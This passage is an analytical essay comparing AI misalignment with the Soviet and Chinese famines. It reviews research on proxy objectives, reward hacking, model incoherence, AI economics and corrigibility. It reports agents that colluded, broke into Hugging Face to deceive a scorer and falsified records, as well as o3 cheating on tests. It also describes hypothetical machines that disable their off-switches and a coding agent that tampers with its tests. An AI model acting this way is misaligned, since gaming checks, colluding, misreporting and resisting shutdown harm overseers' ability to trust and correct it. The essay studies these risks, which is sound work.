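In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of a common type will tend to cause a catastrophe, and that this risk comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". They concede that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless.

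They mean a consequentialist objective, one that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Such an objective is attractive because designers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as developers do when they train a system to imitate people.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent makes the sensors less sensitive, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would probably never get a change to the software accepted, let alone one that could black out a country. The designers could rule out both tricks once they had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues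 argue there are too many possible tricks to list.

Their theorem uses five terms:

- The *true reward* is the score that the designers would give an outcome if they could judge it perfectly.
- The *proxy reward* is the score that the agent maximises.
- The *baseline* is roughly the true reward that a capable agent would get by maximising an arbitrary objective. Precisely, it is the average for the best objective chosen without any information, plus half a standard deviation.
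- The *safety threshold* is the average true reward below which they call the result catastrophic. It lies between the baseline and what an agent could achieve with no information about the world or the designers' wishes.
- The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.

Marklund and colleagues use a robot to explain why an agent with no information does better than one that skilfully pursues an arbitrary objective. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, and few arrangements of the world are good for people.

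Theorem 1 states that if the agent's average result is at least as good as the safety threshold, then:

information ≥ (1 / highest attainability) × KL(Bern(threshold) ‖ Bern(baseline))

The information is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. Bern(p) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability p, so the KL term measures how different two coins are. The attainability term is there because any one good outcome the designers describe may turn out to be impossible, so they need a list of alternatives. If each has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

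Suppose that the highest attainability is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01. The KL term is then:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than most photographs. A person who compares two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could collect.

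Marklund and colleagues believe that the real burden is prohibitive. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives figures of that size only for much more extreme values:

| Highest attainability | Baseline | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01 | 290 kilobytes |
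| One in a million | 0.000001 | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.01 | 290 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 | 290 gigabytes |

The baseline makes little difference unless it is extremely small. For the KL term alone to reach one terabyte, the baseline would have to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). The KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, about seven bits would be enough to pick out a safe one from an agreed list. Safe outcomes may well be extremely rare among all imaginable arrangements of a power grid, but the agent can choose only from the arrangements it can reach, and nobody has measured how rare safe ones are among those.

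If the theorem's assumptions hold, a proxy with less information than the bound requires guarantees an average result below the threshold, but a proxy that meets the bound may still be bad.

### The theorem's assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, an agent that learns it is bad to starve one village learns nothing about starving the next, but people and trained models do generalise from one case to another. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now refers to reaching any outcome in the group.

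They argue that this makes little practical difference, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. That is plausible for groups of near-duplicates, but a group could also be as broad as "everyone has enough to eat", which a capable agent could achieve in countless ways. If the agent had an even chance of reaching the most attainable group, the minimum in the example would fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than five.

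Marklund and colleagues could reply that such a group is too broad to have a single reward, since well-fed people can still be prisoners. The size of the burden therefore depends on how far human values divide into simple groups, which the theorem does not establish.

The theorems also assume that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues think it would be better to update the objective continually, since designers could respond to what they see and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. The smallpox campaign did something similar when its leaders stopped relying on vaccination coverage. Neth is more cautious, because choosing the right new proxy may require measuring the things that were too hard to measure before. Neth also considers a more modest policy of stopping whenever things get worse, which requires only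 that people notice the decline and that the system lets them switch it off.

Finally, the agent in the theorems maximises its proxy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training a model before they release it, and that such a model does not explicitly maximise anything when people use it. They leave open whether it might behave as if it did.

### Goldilocks' Law and the famine

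Marklund and colleagues' third theorem is more hopeful. However little information the designers can convey, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation at which the agent does better than it would with no information. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because too little optimisation gains almost nothing and too much causes a catastrophe. They limit optimisation by penalising the agent for moving away from an uninformed agent's behaviour. The theorem needs only the mild condition that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

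The theorem proves that a good level exists but does not show how to find it. Gao and colleagues had a gold score, so they could see where it peaked. They also found that penalising movement away from the original model worked no better than stopping early.

China's famine does not fit Marklund and colleagues' account well. In that account, an uninformed agent is safe because it can't do much. Mao's government had poor information about the harvest but controlled most of the country's grain, and its ignorance was deadly. Competence therefore has at least two parts, knowing what an action will do and being able to carry it out. In the theorems, an agent that lacks the first also lacks the second, but a government or an AI can have one without the other. An AI put in charge of a food supply before it understood farming would be more like Mao's government than like the robot on the floor.

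### Whether capable systems fail consistently

People who fear a competent agent with a flawed objective also assume that its errors all push in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models each task repeatedly, usually at least thirty times. They divided the errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes between attempts. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias.

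The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

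Hägele and colleagues measure variance as a share of total error, however, and that share can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model's error is 40, of which 10 is variance, and a larger model's error is 10, of which 5 is variance. The share has doubled from 25 to 50 per cent. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the tasks were exam questions or software repairs with a known right answer. Even if the conclusion holds, inconsistent failures can still kill people, as the confusion over China's harvest did. Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important.

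### Understanding what people mean

Critics of the AI argument object more directly that a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing that people need food, whereas someone would have to tell the planner in the village example. A current model asked how to double a country's steel output is unlikely to recommend leaving the harvest to rot. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has long criticised the idea of a "dumb superintelligence", a machine clever enough to outwit humanity but unable to grasp what people obviously meant. On this view, taking instructions too literally is a form of incompetence, and a competent system would stop doing it.

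Understanding would not help a machine whose only objective was a count of tonnes, but developers no longer rely on such objectives alone. They also train models on human judgements of whole answers. A person rating a plan will mark it down for starving villagers even if nobody listed food as a requirement, so raters can supply much of what the designers forgot. The method seems to work. When OpenAI used it to train its InstructGPT models in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

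The usual reply is that understanding a wish is different from being motivated to fulfil it. GPT-3, for example, was more than a hundred times larger than InstructGPT and probably knew at least as much about what people mean, but nobody had trained it to act on that knowledge. In 1959 the cadres understood Mao's request for honest figures, and most ignored it. More recently, o3 cheated on coding tests, although METR found that it could recognise, when asked, that its users would not have wanted it to cheat.

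Training on human judgement gives an AI some of the missing motivation, but it rewards what the judges approve of, which may differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Their own experiments leave out this kind of error because they treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so the real problem may be worse than their curves suggest. *Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that people's preferences are often inconsistent, so even observing their choices perfectly would not yield one clear objective.

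A better understanding of people could also remove a safeguard. Suppose developers tell a system to do whatever people would approve of. While the system is unsure what that is, it has a reason to ask questions and to stop when somebody objects. Once it can predict approval accurately, an objection gives it no new information. Approval is also only a proxy for what the developers want, and a system that has become very good at getting it may also predict that people approve of a plan more readily when they haven't heard the bad news.

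There is now fairly strong evidence that capable models understand ordinary instructions, so it is less plausible that a machine would ruin the world by taking its orders literally. A system that knows what people want but has learned to pursue something slightly different is more plausible, because weaker versions already exist. Training brings models much closer to doing what people mean, but nobody knows whether developers can close the remaining gap as quickly as capability grows. Gao and colleagues' results for two model sizes suggest that the gap need not widen. But if the logarithmic relationship that Aouad and colleagues report also holds for human raters, closing the gap by collecting more judgements will soon become very expensive.

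## Many human agents compared with one artificial system

Mao and Stalin had to act through millions of people, who could do the work badly or refuse. Those people disagreed with one another, some pitied the villagers, and both governments needed the villagers' labour. Any of these constraints might have limited the harm, and a single AI system might face none of them. This difference matters only to the extent that the constraints did limit the harm.

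### Disunity and refusal

Peasant resistance halted Soviet collectivisation once, for a few months in 1930. The secret police recorded more than 13,000 peasant disturbances that year, involving over two million people. In March Stalin published an article that blamed overzealous local officials, and peasants took it as permission to leave the collective farms. The share of households in the farms fell from more than half to less than a quarter by the summer. The government then resumed the campaign while deporting the people it thought most likely to lead resistance, and by 1932 most households were in collective farms again.

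Some officials resisted too. In August 1932 Stalin complained in a letter that about fifty district party committees in Ukraine had called the grain plan unrealistic. In the Ukrainian district of Orikhiv, local leaders let farms set aside seed before they delivered grain. Stalin sent the case to party organisations across the country that December and demanded prison terms of five to ten years. In July 1959 Zhang Kaifan, a deputy governor of Anhui, visited his home county, found people starving and closed the communal kitchens so that families could cook for themselves. Mao denounced him, the province imprisoned him, and the kitchens reopened.

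Villagers in both countries hid grain. In China some production teams reported less than they had harvested and shared out the difference, and early in 1959 Mao told colleagues that the teams had reason to. Hidden grain kept people alive, but it also gave officials an excuse to disbelieve villagers who had nothing left, so it probably made things worse for those who hadn't hidden any.

Differences in zeal among provincial leaders also helped some people and hurt others. Anhui, whose leader Zeng Xisheng was among the most enthusiastic, fared far worse than neighbouring Jiangsu. The two provinces differed in other ways, but zeal very likely contributed to the gap. A single planner would have treated them alike, which could have meant fewer deaths in Anhui or many more in Jiangsu.

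### Pity, and how the states got round it

People who carry out a cruel policy can see its victims, and some can't bring themselves to continue. Zhang Fuhong, a party secretary in Guangshan county, Xinyang, opposed the inflated harvest figures, and his colleagues beat him to death in November 1959. In the spring of 1933 the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about officials who tortured farmers in his district to make them give up grain. Stalin sent the district some food but replied that its farmers were waging a silent war against the state.

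Most of the people who took the grain did not stop. Lev Kopelev, a young activist who searched Ukrainian houses for grain, later wrote that he saw people dying of hunger but treated his pity as a weakness, because he believed he was serving the revolution. Other collectors were afraid, or wanted a share of what they found. Governments can also choose whom to send. In 1930 the Soviet state sent about 25,000 factory workers to run the new collective farms, partly because it did not trust the villagers to run them.

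Officials who felt pity therefore saved some people in some places. But each state needed only enough pitiless officials to carry out its policies, even if they were uncommon, and it could promote them and punish the rest.

The closest AI equivalent to an official's conscience is a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. This tendency might be a better safeguard, since every copy of the model has it and none has a family to protect. But it is also easier to remove. Stalin had to replace or frighten reluctant officials one at a time, whereas someone who controls a model's training can change every copy at once. Any gap in the training also affects every copy.

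### The need for workers

Economists have a more hopeful argument that doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. In 1993 Mancur Olson asked why Chinese peasants in the 1920s might have preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to bandits who robbed them and moved on. Passing bandits have no reason to leave anything behind, but a warlord who stays wants a harvest to tax next year, so he takes less and keeps other bandits out. Olson called this stake in the output of a whole society an encompassing interest.

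Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies the idea to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants people's zinc so that it can make paperclips. It is too strong for people to punish, and they have nowhere to flee. It can seize everything now, after which people have little reason to produce more, or it can take a moderate amount every year. Let S be what it gets in the year it seizes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T the yearly amount if it taxes people instead. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T larger than s. Let δ be the value the AI places today on a unit of zinc that it will receive next year, as a fraction of a unit now. It will tax if:

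δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is what the AI later loses by a seizure, and the right side is what it gains at once. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily be this patient, because a digital system has no natural lifespan and nearly all its existence lies in the future. The paper also warns that attempts to make AI short-sighted, which some researchers favour to stop it seeking power, could make a powerful system more predatory.

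The famines are a hard test for this argument because both governments relied on peasants for grain and so had an encompassing interest in the countryside.

One answer is that a ruler's interest is in total output, and a great many people can die without reducing it much. Thirty million deaths, the middle estimate for China, would be under 5 per cent of the population, and the dead were disproportionately too old or too young to do much farm work. According to Davies and Wheatcroft, the Soviet government released about 320,000 tonnes of grain as food aid between February and July 1933, and officials gave priority to people who could work in the fields. The government still needed peasants, and later that year it replaced some of those it had starved by moving more than 100,000 people from Russia and Belarus into emptied Ukrainian villages. Thompson allows for something like this in discussing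 enslavement, where a patient AI would provide healthcare and education if they raised the value it could extract. People who would never produce enough to justify their care would get nothing from that arrangement.

The theory explains Kazakhstan less well. The herds there shrank by about nine-tenths, which did not benefit a state that wanted meat and wool. Its officials did not understand nomadic herding, and the model cannot represent such a mistake because the AI in it knows the outcome of each action.

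Thompson could also reply that the famines fit the model because the two governments were impatient. According to the paper, the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is myopic. Peasants could not punish either state, and both states restricted their movement. Stalin said in 1931 that the Soviet Union had ten years to catch up with its rivals or they would crush it, and China's leaders were in a hurry to repay their Soviet debt.

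A long-term stake in a country doesn't guarantee that its ruler will act on it. Stalin ruled for twenty years after the Soviet famine and Mao for fifteen after the Chinese one, but pressure from rivals or their own ambition led them to act as though they had no such stake. An AI that could in principle run forever might also disregard the long term if it expected another AI to overtake it or its developers to switch it off.

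Thompson also argues that an AI with only one chance to take things would have to pay people in advance for anything beyond what they need to live on, because they could otherwise refuse to produce it and leave nothing worth stealing. Soviet peasants tried a version of this. Many worked as little as they could on the collective farms because the state took what they grew, and Stalin complained about this to Sholokhov. The state sent brigades to take the food the peasants were living on instead of paying them to produce more. Thompson assumes that an AI would rather ignore people than rob them of so little, because it has better uses for its time. That may be true of a superintelligence, but the Soviet state had hungry cities to feed and was willing to take even that little.

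All of this concerns rulers who need workers. Thompson's condition can also show what happens as the need disappears, if we keep S at 100 and T at 40 and change only what the AI gets in the years after a seizure:

| After the AI seizes everything | Yearly amount it gets (s) | δ needed for it to tax instead |
|---|---|---|
| People largely stop producing | 10 | 0.67 |
| Force keeps most of them working | 35 | 0.92 |
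| Machines take over their land and mines | 60 | No value is high enough |

The last row violates Thompson's assumption that taxing people yields more per year than having robbed them. A more patient AI then has more reason to rob people, because it gives more weight to the extra 20 units a year that it would get without them.

Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, its time might be worth more on engineering problems, so it would leave the mining to them. Comparative advantage explains why two existing parties gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that either will earn enough to survive. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because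 the work they could still do was no longer worth their feed. Similarly, a self-interested AI would want the land that feeds a miner if that land could instead run machines that produce ten times as much.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal, though it might do great damage as a side effect, and people could then bribe it to stop. But such an AI would be hard to bribe, because people would have little to offer it. Chinese and Soviet peasants had some protection because the state depended on them. Advanced AI is most likely to differ from the famine cases in lacking this dependence, so here the comparison understates the danger.

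### Corporations, states and what a precedent can refute

Writers who compare organisations with AI mostly use companies as their example. A large company can do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner, and it pursues profit, which is not the same as human welfare. Some people conclude that we already live with misaligned superintelligences and manage reasonably well.

The usual answer is that companies are superhuman only at work that they can divide up. Choosing a strategy is harder to divide. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves. Asking more people for ideas helps, but with diminishing returns. Suppose people think independently and the quality of their ideas is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten ideas then averages about 131, the best of a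 thousand about 165, and the best of a million about 197. Somebody in charge must also recognise the best idea. Mao's government, for example, overruled Chinese scientists who knew what sparrows ate.

A superintelligence might differ from a company in several other ways, and a state such as Mao's shares some of the company's limits but not all:

| How a superintelligence might differ from a company | Would it differ from Mao's state too? |
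|---|---|
| It thinks and reacts far faster than people do | Yes, since the state was no quicker than its officials |
| It can redesign its own thinking | Yes, since the state could retrain or replace officials but not improve human brains |
| It can run many copies of itself that cooperate fully | Yes, since officials had aims of their own |
| It can find strategies that nobody has imagined | Yes |
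| It has no equals and no authority above it | Partly, since China had foreign rivals but nobody inside the country could overrule Mao |
| It would be willing to kill everyone | Partly, since the state let millions of its people starve but its officials meant to survive |

The last two rows matter most for the famines. A company is restrained by courts, competitors and employees who can resign, and its managers can go to prison for what it does. Villagers in 1959 had none of these protections. States are therefore a better precedent than companies for the harm a powerful agent does when nobody can restrain it. But they are not a precedent for extinction, because the people who make up a state won't knowingly carry out a plan that would kill them too.

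Humanity has survived every organisation so far, including Mao's state, but the difference in size between those organisations and AI means this does not show that humanity will probably survive AI. Hydrogen bombs and supernovae both release energy by fusion, and governments have kept the bombs under control for decades, but a supernova would still be unmanageable because it is so much larger.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that the relentless AI technologists fear is a picture of their own companies, and that they have projected their own attitudes onto it. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts that companies resemble AI systems, since both may be optimisers that ignore much of what people value. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships are worth having, but the company has no incentive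 to act on that knowledge. However, he thinks it strange to dismiss the danger of AI because of this resemblance. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that they are therefore impossible. Some of his readers objected that Chiang was attacking capitalism and did not need to refute fears about AI, in which case the two arguments hardly conflict.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) examines the standard argument that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that most such goals will be terrible for people, and that the systems will gain control of the future. Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" and finds that most of the steps still work. Companies pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they accumulate power. Yet few people expect companies to end humanity, so the argument must be incomplete. Someone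 could reply that companies are made of people, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough, but then the argument about AI has to include these factors and show that AI differs from companies in them.

The result is less comforting if we replace "corporations" with "states". Powerful states with bad goals have killed tens of millions of people, so the argument proves too much about states if its conclusion is extinction, but not if its conclusion is mass death.

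Alexander's and Grace's arguments are compatible. Alexander shows that a resemblance to familiar organisations cannot refute the fear of AI, and Grace shows that people who fear AI need a reason to think it would lack whatever has restrained those organisations. One restraint is that organisations depend on workers, but machines could replace them. Another is disunity among an organisation's members. The usual reason to think AI would lack this restraint is that it would be a single coherent optimiser, which researchers have begun to test.

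### Whether an AI acts as one agent

Grace doubts that useful AI systems need to be coherent. A system could help a supermarket make money by acting as a competent manager would, without searching for every possible way to raise profits or trying to take over the world. Its designers would have a reason to prefer such a system if relentless optimisers tend to do damage.

Hägele and colleagues, who found in experiments that models' errors become less consistent with longer reasoning, make a similar argument. A language model produces one step after another, and they argue that very few systems that work this way will behave as optimisers of a fixed goal. Developers have to train models to behave like that, which may be no easier than training them to have good values.

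In one test, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate, step by step, an optimiser searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their consistent error shrank faster than their inconsistent error. The larger models had learned which point to aim for sooner than they had learned to keep moving towards it over many steps. In another test, the researchers compared a model's repeated attempts at the same question. Attempts that happened to be longer than usual were less consistent, though about equally accurate on average.

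In one survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The survey measured opinions about organisations rather than how organisations behave, but the result matches the history. China's government could do far more than any village, yet in 1959 it was telling its officials to be honest while ruining those who were.

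Critics say that these experiments are weak evidence. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper defines "incoherence" technically, as the share of error that varies between attempts, but then uses the word in its ordinary sense. A model that guesses when it doesn't know an answer will vary between attempts, but this doesn't show that its aims are confused. Hägele and colleagues partly allowed for this in the multiple-choice tests by letting the leading models give a probability for each option. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that an explanation unrelated to the particular models could explain the results equally well. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

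The paper's caveat about badly specified objectives is more important for the famines. Consistent error can come from a bad training objective or from a model that departs from its objective. Hägele and colleagues' evidence that AI fails erratically comes from tasks whose objectives they believe were sound. They worry that if an objective is badly specified, the error it causes would come to dominate, because greater capability reduces other kinds of error but not this one. Mao's steel target would be such an objective.

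One of their results also suggests that many erratic systems could add up to a consistent one. They collected 320 answers to each of a set of science questions from OpenAI's o4-mini model and averaged them in groups. Averaging cancels random mistakes but not shared ones, so the inconsistent part of the error fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the consistent part did not change. If a single copy had an error of 10, half of it consistent, the average of a hundred copies would have an error of 5.05, of which 99 per cent would be consistent.

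Combining the answers of many copies works only where someone can do so before acting on them. When copies act separately in the world, their mistakes may accumulate because actions are often irreversible, as Hägele and colleagues point out. The similarity of agents' errors and aims therefore matters more than whether there are many agents or one. China's cadres had their own private worries, but they faced the same superiors and the same risk to their careers, and most of them inflated their harvest figures. Copies of an AI model are similar even without shared pressure.

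Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since provided an example of what many copies can do together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work, so that they could deceive it.

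Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, which gave them a common interest in cheating, and they began to divide up the work without being ordered to cooperate. One agent became a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to help the others. At the height of the attack, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

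The agents hardly acted as a single mind. They duplicated work, sometimes quarrelled, and late in the period developed a way to sign messages because of impersonation. They had found a way to get full marks within hours, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had done it. According to Wijk and colleagues, it would not have. That basic mistake led to much of what followed, including the attack. Mao's officials likewise organised their effort around a false belief.

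OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 are those that found the message board, so they were probably more inclined to look for a way round the rules. All of them ran on a small number of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents with conflicting goals might not have cooperated. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their account, though they say they noted any important removals.

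*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report on a discussion forum, highlights an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Like Zhang Kaifan's refusal in Anhui, the agent's refusal did little to stop the others. But the other agents cooperated once they found one another, without the purges and promotions that Mao and Stalin had to use to get most of their officials to go along.

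The claim that a state is many agents and an AI is one does not always hold, because advanced AI may well consist of thousands of agents that make different mistakes. That would not restore the protection that disunity sometimes gave villagers, because agents with the same training may agree on a harmful course sooner than people would.

The incident also affects the comparison between AI systems and cadres. Chinese officials competed with one another, so a sceptical inspector could learn something by comparing neighbouring counties' claims. Agents that share information can avoid contradicting each other, and the agents in this incident were very interested in altering the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. Developers who rely on such records, or who ask one copy of a model to check another, cannot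 assume that the copies will behave like rivals.

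## Stopping a failing campaign and switching off a failing AI

China's leaders had a good opportunity to end the Great Leap Forward in July 1959, before the state collected the harvest that most of the famine's victims depended on. They met that month at the mountain resort of Lushan, and many of them expected to moderate the campaign. Mao himself had spent the spring urging officials to lower their targets.

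### Lushan and the delay

Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had visited his home province of Hunan late in 1958 and distrusted its harvest figures. On 14 July he wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements, then criticised the exaggerated reports, the waste in the backyard furnaces and what he called "petty-bourgeois fanaticism". Mao had copies handed to everyone at the meeting. On 23 July he attacked the letter and threatened to raise a new army in the countryside if the existing one sided with Peng. The other leaders backed Mao, including some who shared Peng's doubts. In August the Central Committee condemned Peng and three of his supporters as an anti-party clique, and he soon lost his post.

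The leaders had met to restrain excessive zeal, but they ended up pursuing people they considered not zealous enough. Over the following months the party purged or punished more than three million members. Local officials who had quietly relaxed the Leap now enforced it again, and that autumn the state collected more grain from a smaller harvest.

Frank Dikötter argues that if the leadership had changed course at Lushan, the famine would have killed millions rather than tens of millions. A rough calculation supports this. China's official death rate was 14.6 per thousand in 1959, 25.4 in 1960 and 14.2 in 1961. Against the pre-famine average of 10.7, this implies nearly ten million excess deaths in 1960, about two-thirds of the total for the three years. Kasahara and Li estimate that taking only the 1957 share of the harvest would have reduced deaths by 61 per cent. This implies that if the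 leaders had returned to that share at Lushan, about six million of the people who died in 1960 might have lived, or twice as many if the famine killed thirty million in all. The change would not have saved everyone, because farms had already sown too little that spring.

### The retreat of 1960–62

Mao changed course only after the shortage had reached the cities. By the summer of 1960 Beijing and Tianjin had little more than a week's grain in reserve, and in October Mao learned of the mass deaths in Xinyang. On 3 November the central government sent rural officials an emergency directive that let families keep private plots and trade at local markets again. In 1961 it imported grain on a large scale and lowered procurement. It also began sending some twenty million people from the cities back to the villages, to have fewer people to feed with procured grain.

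Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, spent several weeks that spring in his home province of Hunan, where villagers told him about the deaths and how much they hated the communal kitchens. In June the party made the kitchens voluntary, and most of them soon closed. In January 1962 more than 7,000 officials gathered in Beijing to discuss what had gone wrong. Liu told them that peasants in Hunan blamed nature for three-tenths of the disaster and people for seven-tenths. Mao criticised himself, though mildly.

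Mao kept the power to undo the correction, and he later reversed part of it. Zeng Xisheng, the zealous leader of Anhui, had responded to the famine by letting households farm their own fields, but Mao ended such experiments in 1962. Mao turned on Liu during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval he began in 1966, and Liu died in custody in 1969. Peng never regained his position and died in 1974 after years of persecution. Household farming returned across China only after Mao died in 1976.

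The Soviet government gave relief in 1933 but did not change course to the same extent. It had lowered Ukraine's grain quota three times between August 1932 and January 1933, from about 5.8 million tonnes to 3.6 million, but many villages could not deliver even the reduced amount, and collectors kept searching houses. Between February and July it released 320,000 tonnes of food aid, some of which went to other regions. Even if all of it had been shared equally among Ukraine's roughly thirty million people, each would have had only about 60 grams a day. The government continued to export grain that spring. It did replace its shifting demands with deliveries fixed in advance for each hectare, so that farms would know how much they could keep. A better harvest ended the famine later that year, and Stalin kept the collective farms.

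Both governments could change course because their leaders responded to some kinds of evidence, though very late. Mao responded partly to a threat to the cities' food supply, which the state already valued. His colleagues could in theory have outvoted him at Lushan, but none was prepared to try. Those who outlived him reversed policies he had refused to give up. Most of the population also survived. China's death rate was back to normal by 1962, and its grain harvest had recovered to the 1957 level by about 1965. A superintelligent AI might not be open to persuasion, would not grow old, and might leave nobody to rebuild. Researchers have therefore tried to design a system that accepts correction from the start.

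### Corrigibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, introduced the term for this property. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls an AI corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the reasons that a rational agent would ordinarily have to resist. Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions for such a system:

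1. It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes or builds new systems.

Mao failed the first of these at Lushan by refusing correction, and then failed the fourth by purging people who might have corrected him later.

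Corrigibility is appealing partly because designers would not have to write down everything people value. Nayebi (2026) describes it as a more neutral aim, since the system only has to remain open to correction if it goes wrong. If designers left something out, such as the harvest in the village that made steel, the damage would be limited because somebody could notice the hunger and stop the system.

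A system with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Suppose a machine expects to make 100 tonnes of steel if it keeps running and none if it is switched off, and it estimates a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off. That risk lowers its expected output by five tonnes. If disabling the switch would reduce its output by only one tonne, it scores higher by doing so, even if it has no fear of death or instinct for survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is dead. The system also has a reason to prevent changes to its objective. If its designers plan to add food to the steel machine's objective, the machine can predict that it will then make less steel, and it evaluates the change by its current objective.

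One remedy is to reward the machine for being switched off. If it expects to score 100 by continuing, the designers give it 100 for shutting down, so that it has no reason to prefer either. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains why this can easily fail. The machine might find a slightly better use for the shutdown button's parts, and if the scrap is worth even a tenth of a tonne of steel, it will take the button apart. Designers could instead keep adjusting the reward so that every option stays exactly equal, but then nothing determines which one the machine will choose. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and found none that could be shown to meet all their conditions.

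### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach, in which a robot is designed to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off; or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to the person, and the robot is uncertain whether the plan is worth more or less than that.

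Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts at once, it expects:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If it defers to someone who always judges correctly, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one does not:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth twice as much, so the robot has a reason to leave its switch alone. The person's decision gives it information it lacks, and it loses nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any such plan when the person is perfectly rational, and that the robot strictly prefers to defer if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

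Now suppose that the person errs with probability e, and is equally likely to stop a good plan and to approve a bad one. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If the robot expects the person's judgement to be worse than that, then by its own estimate it serves the person's interests better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, where nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch.

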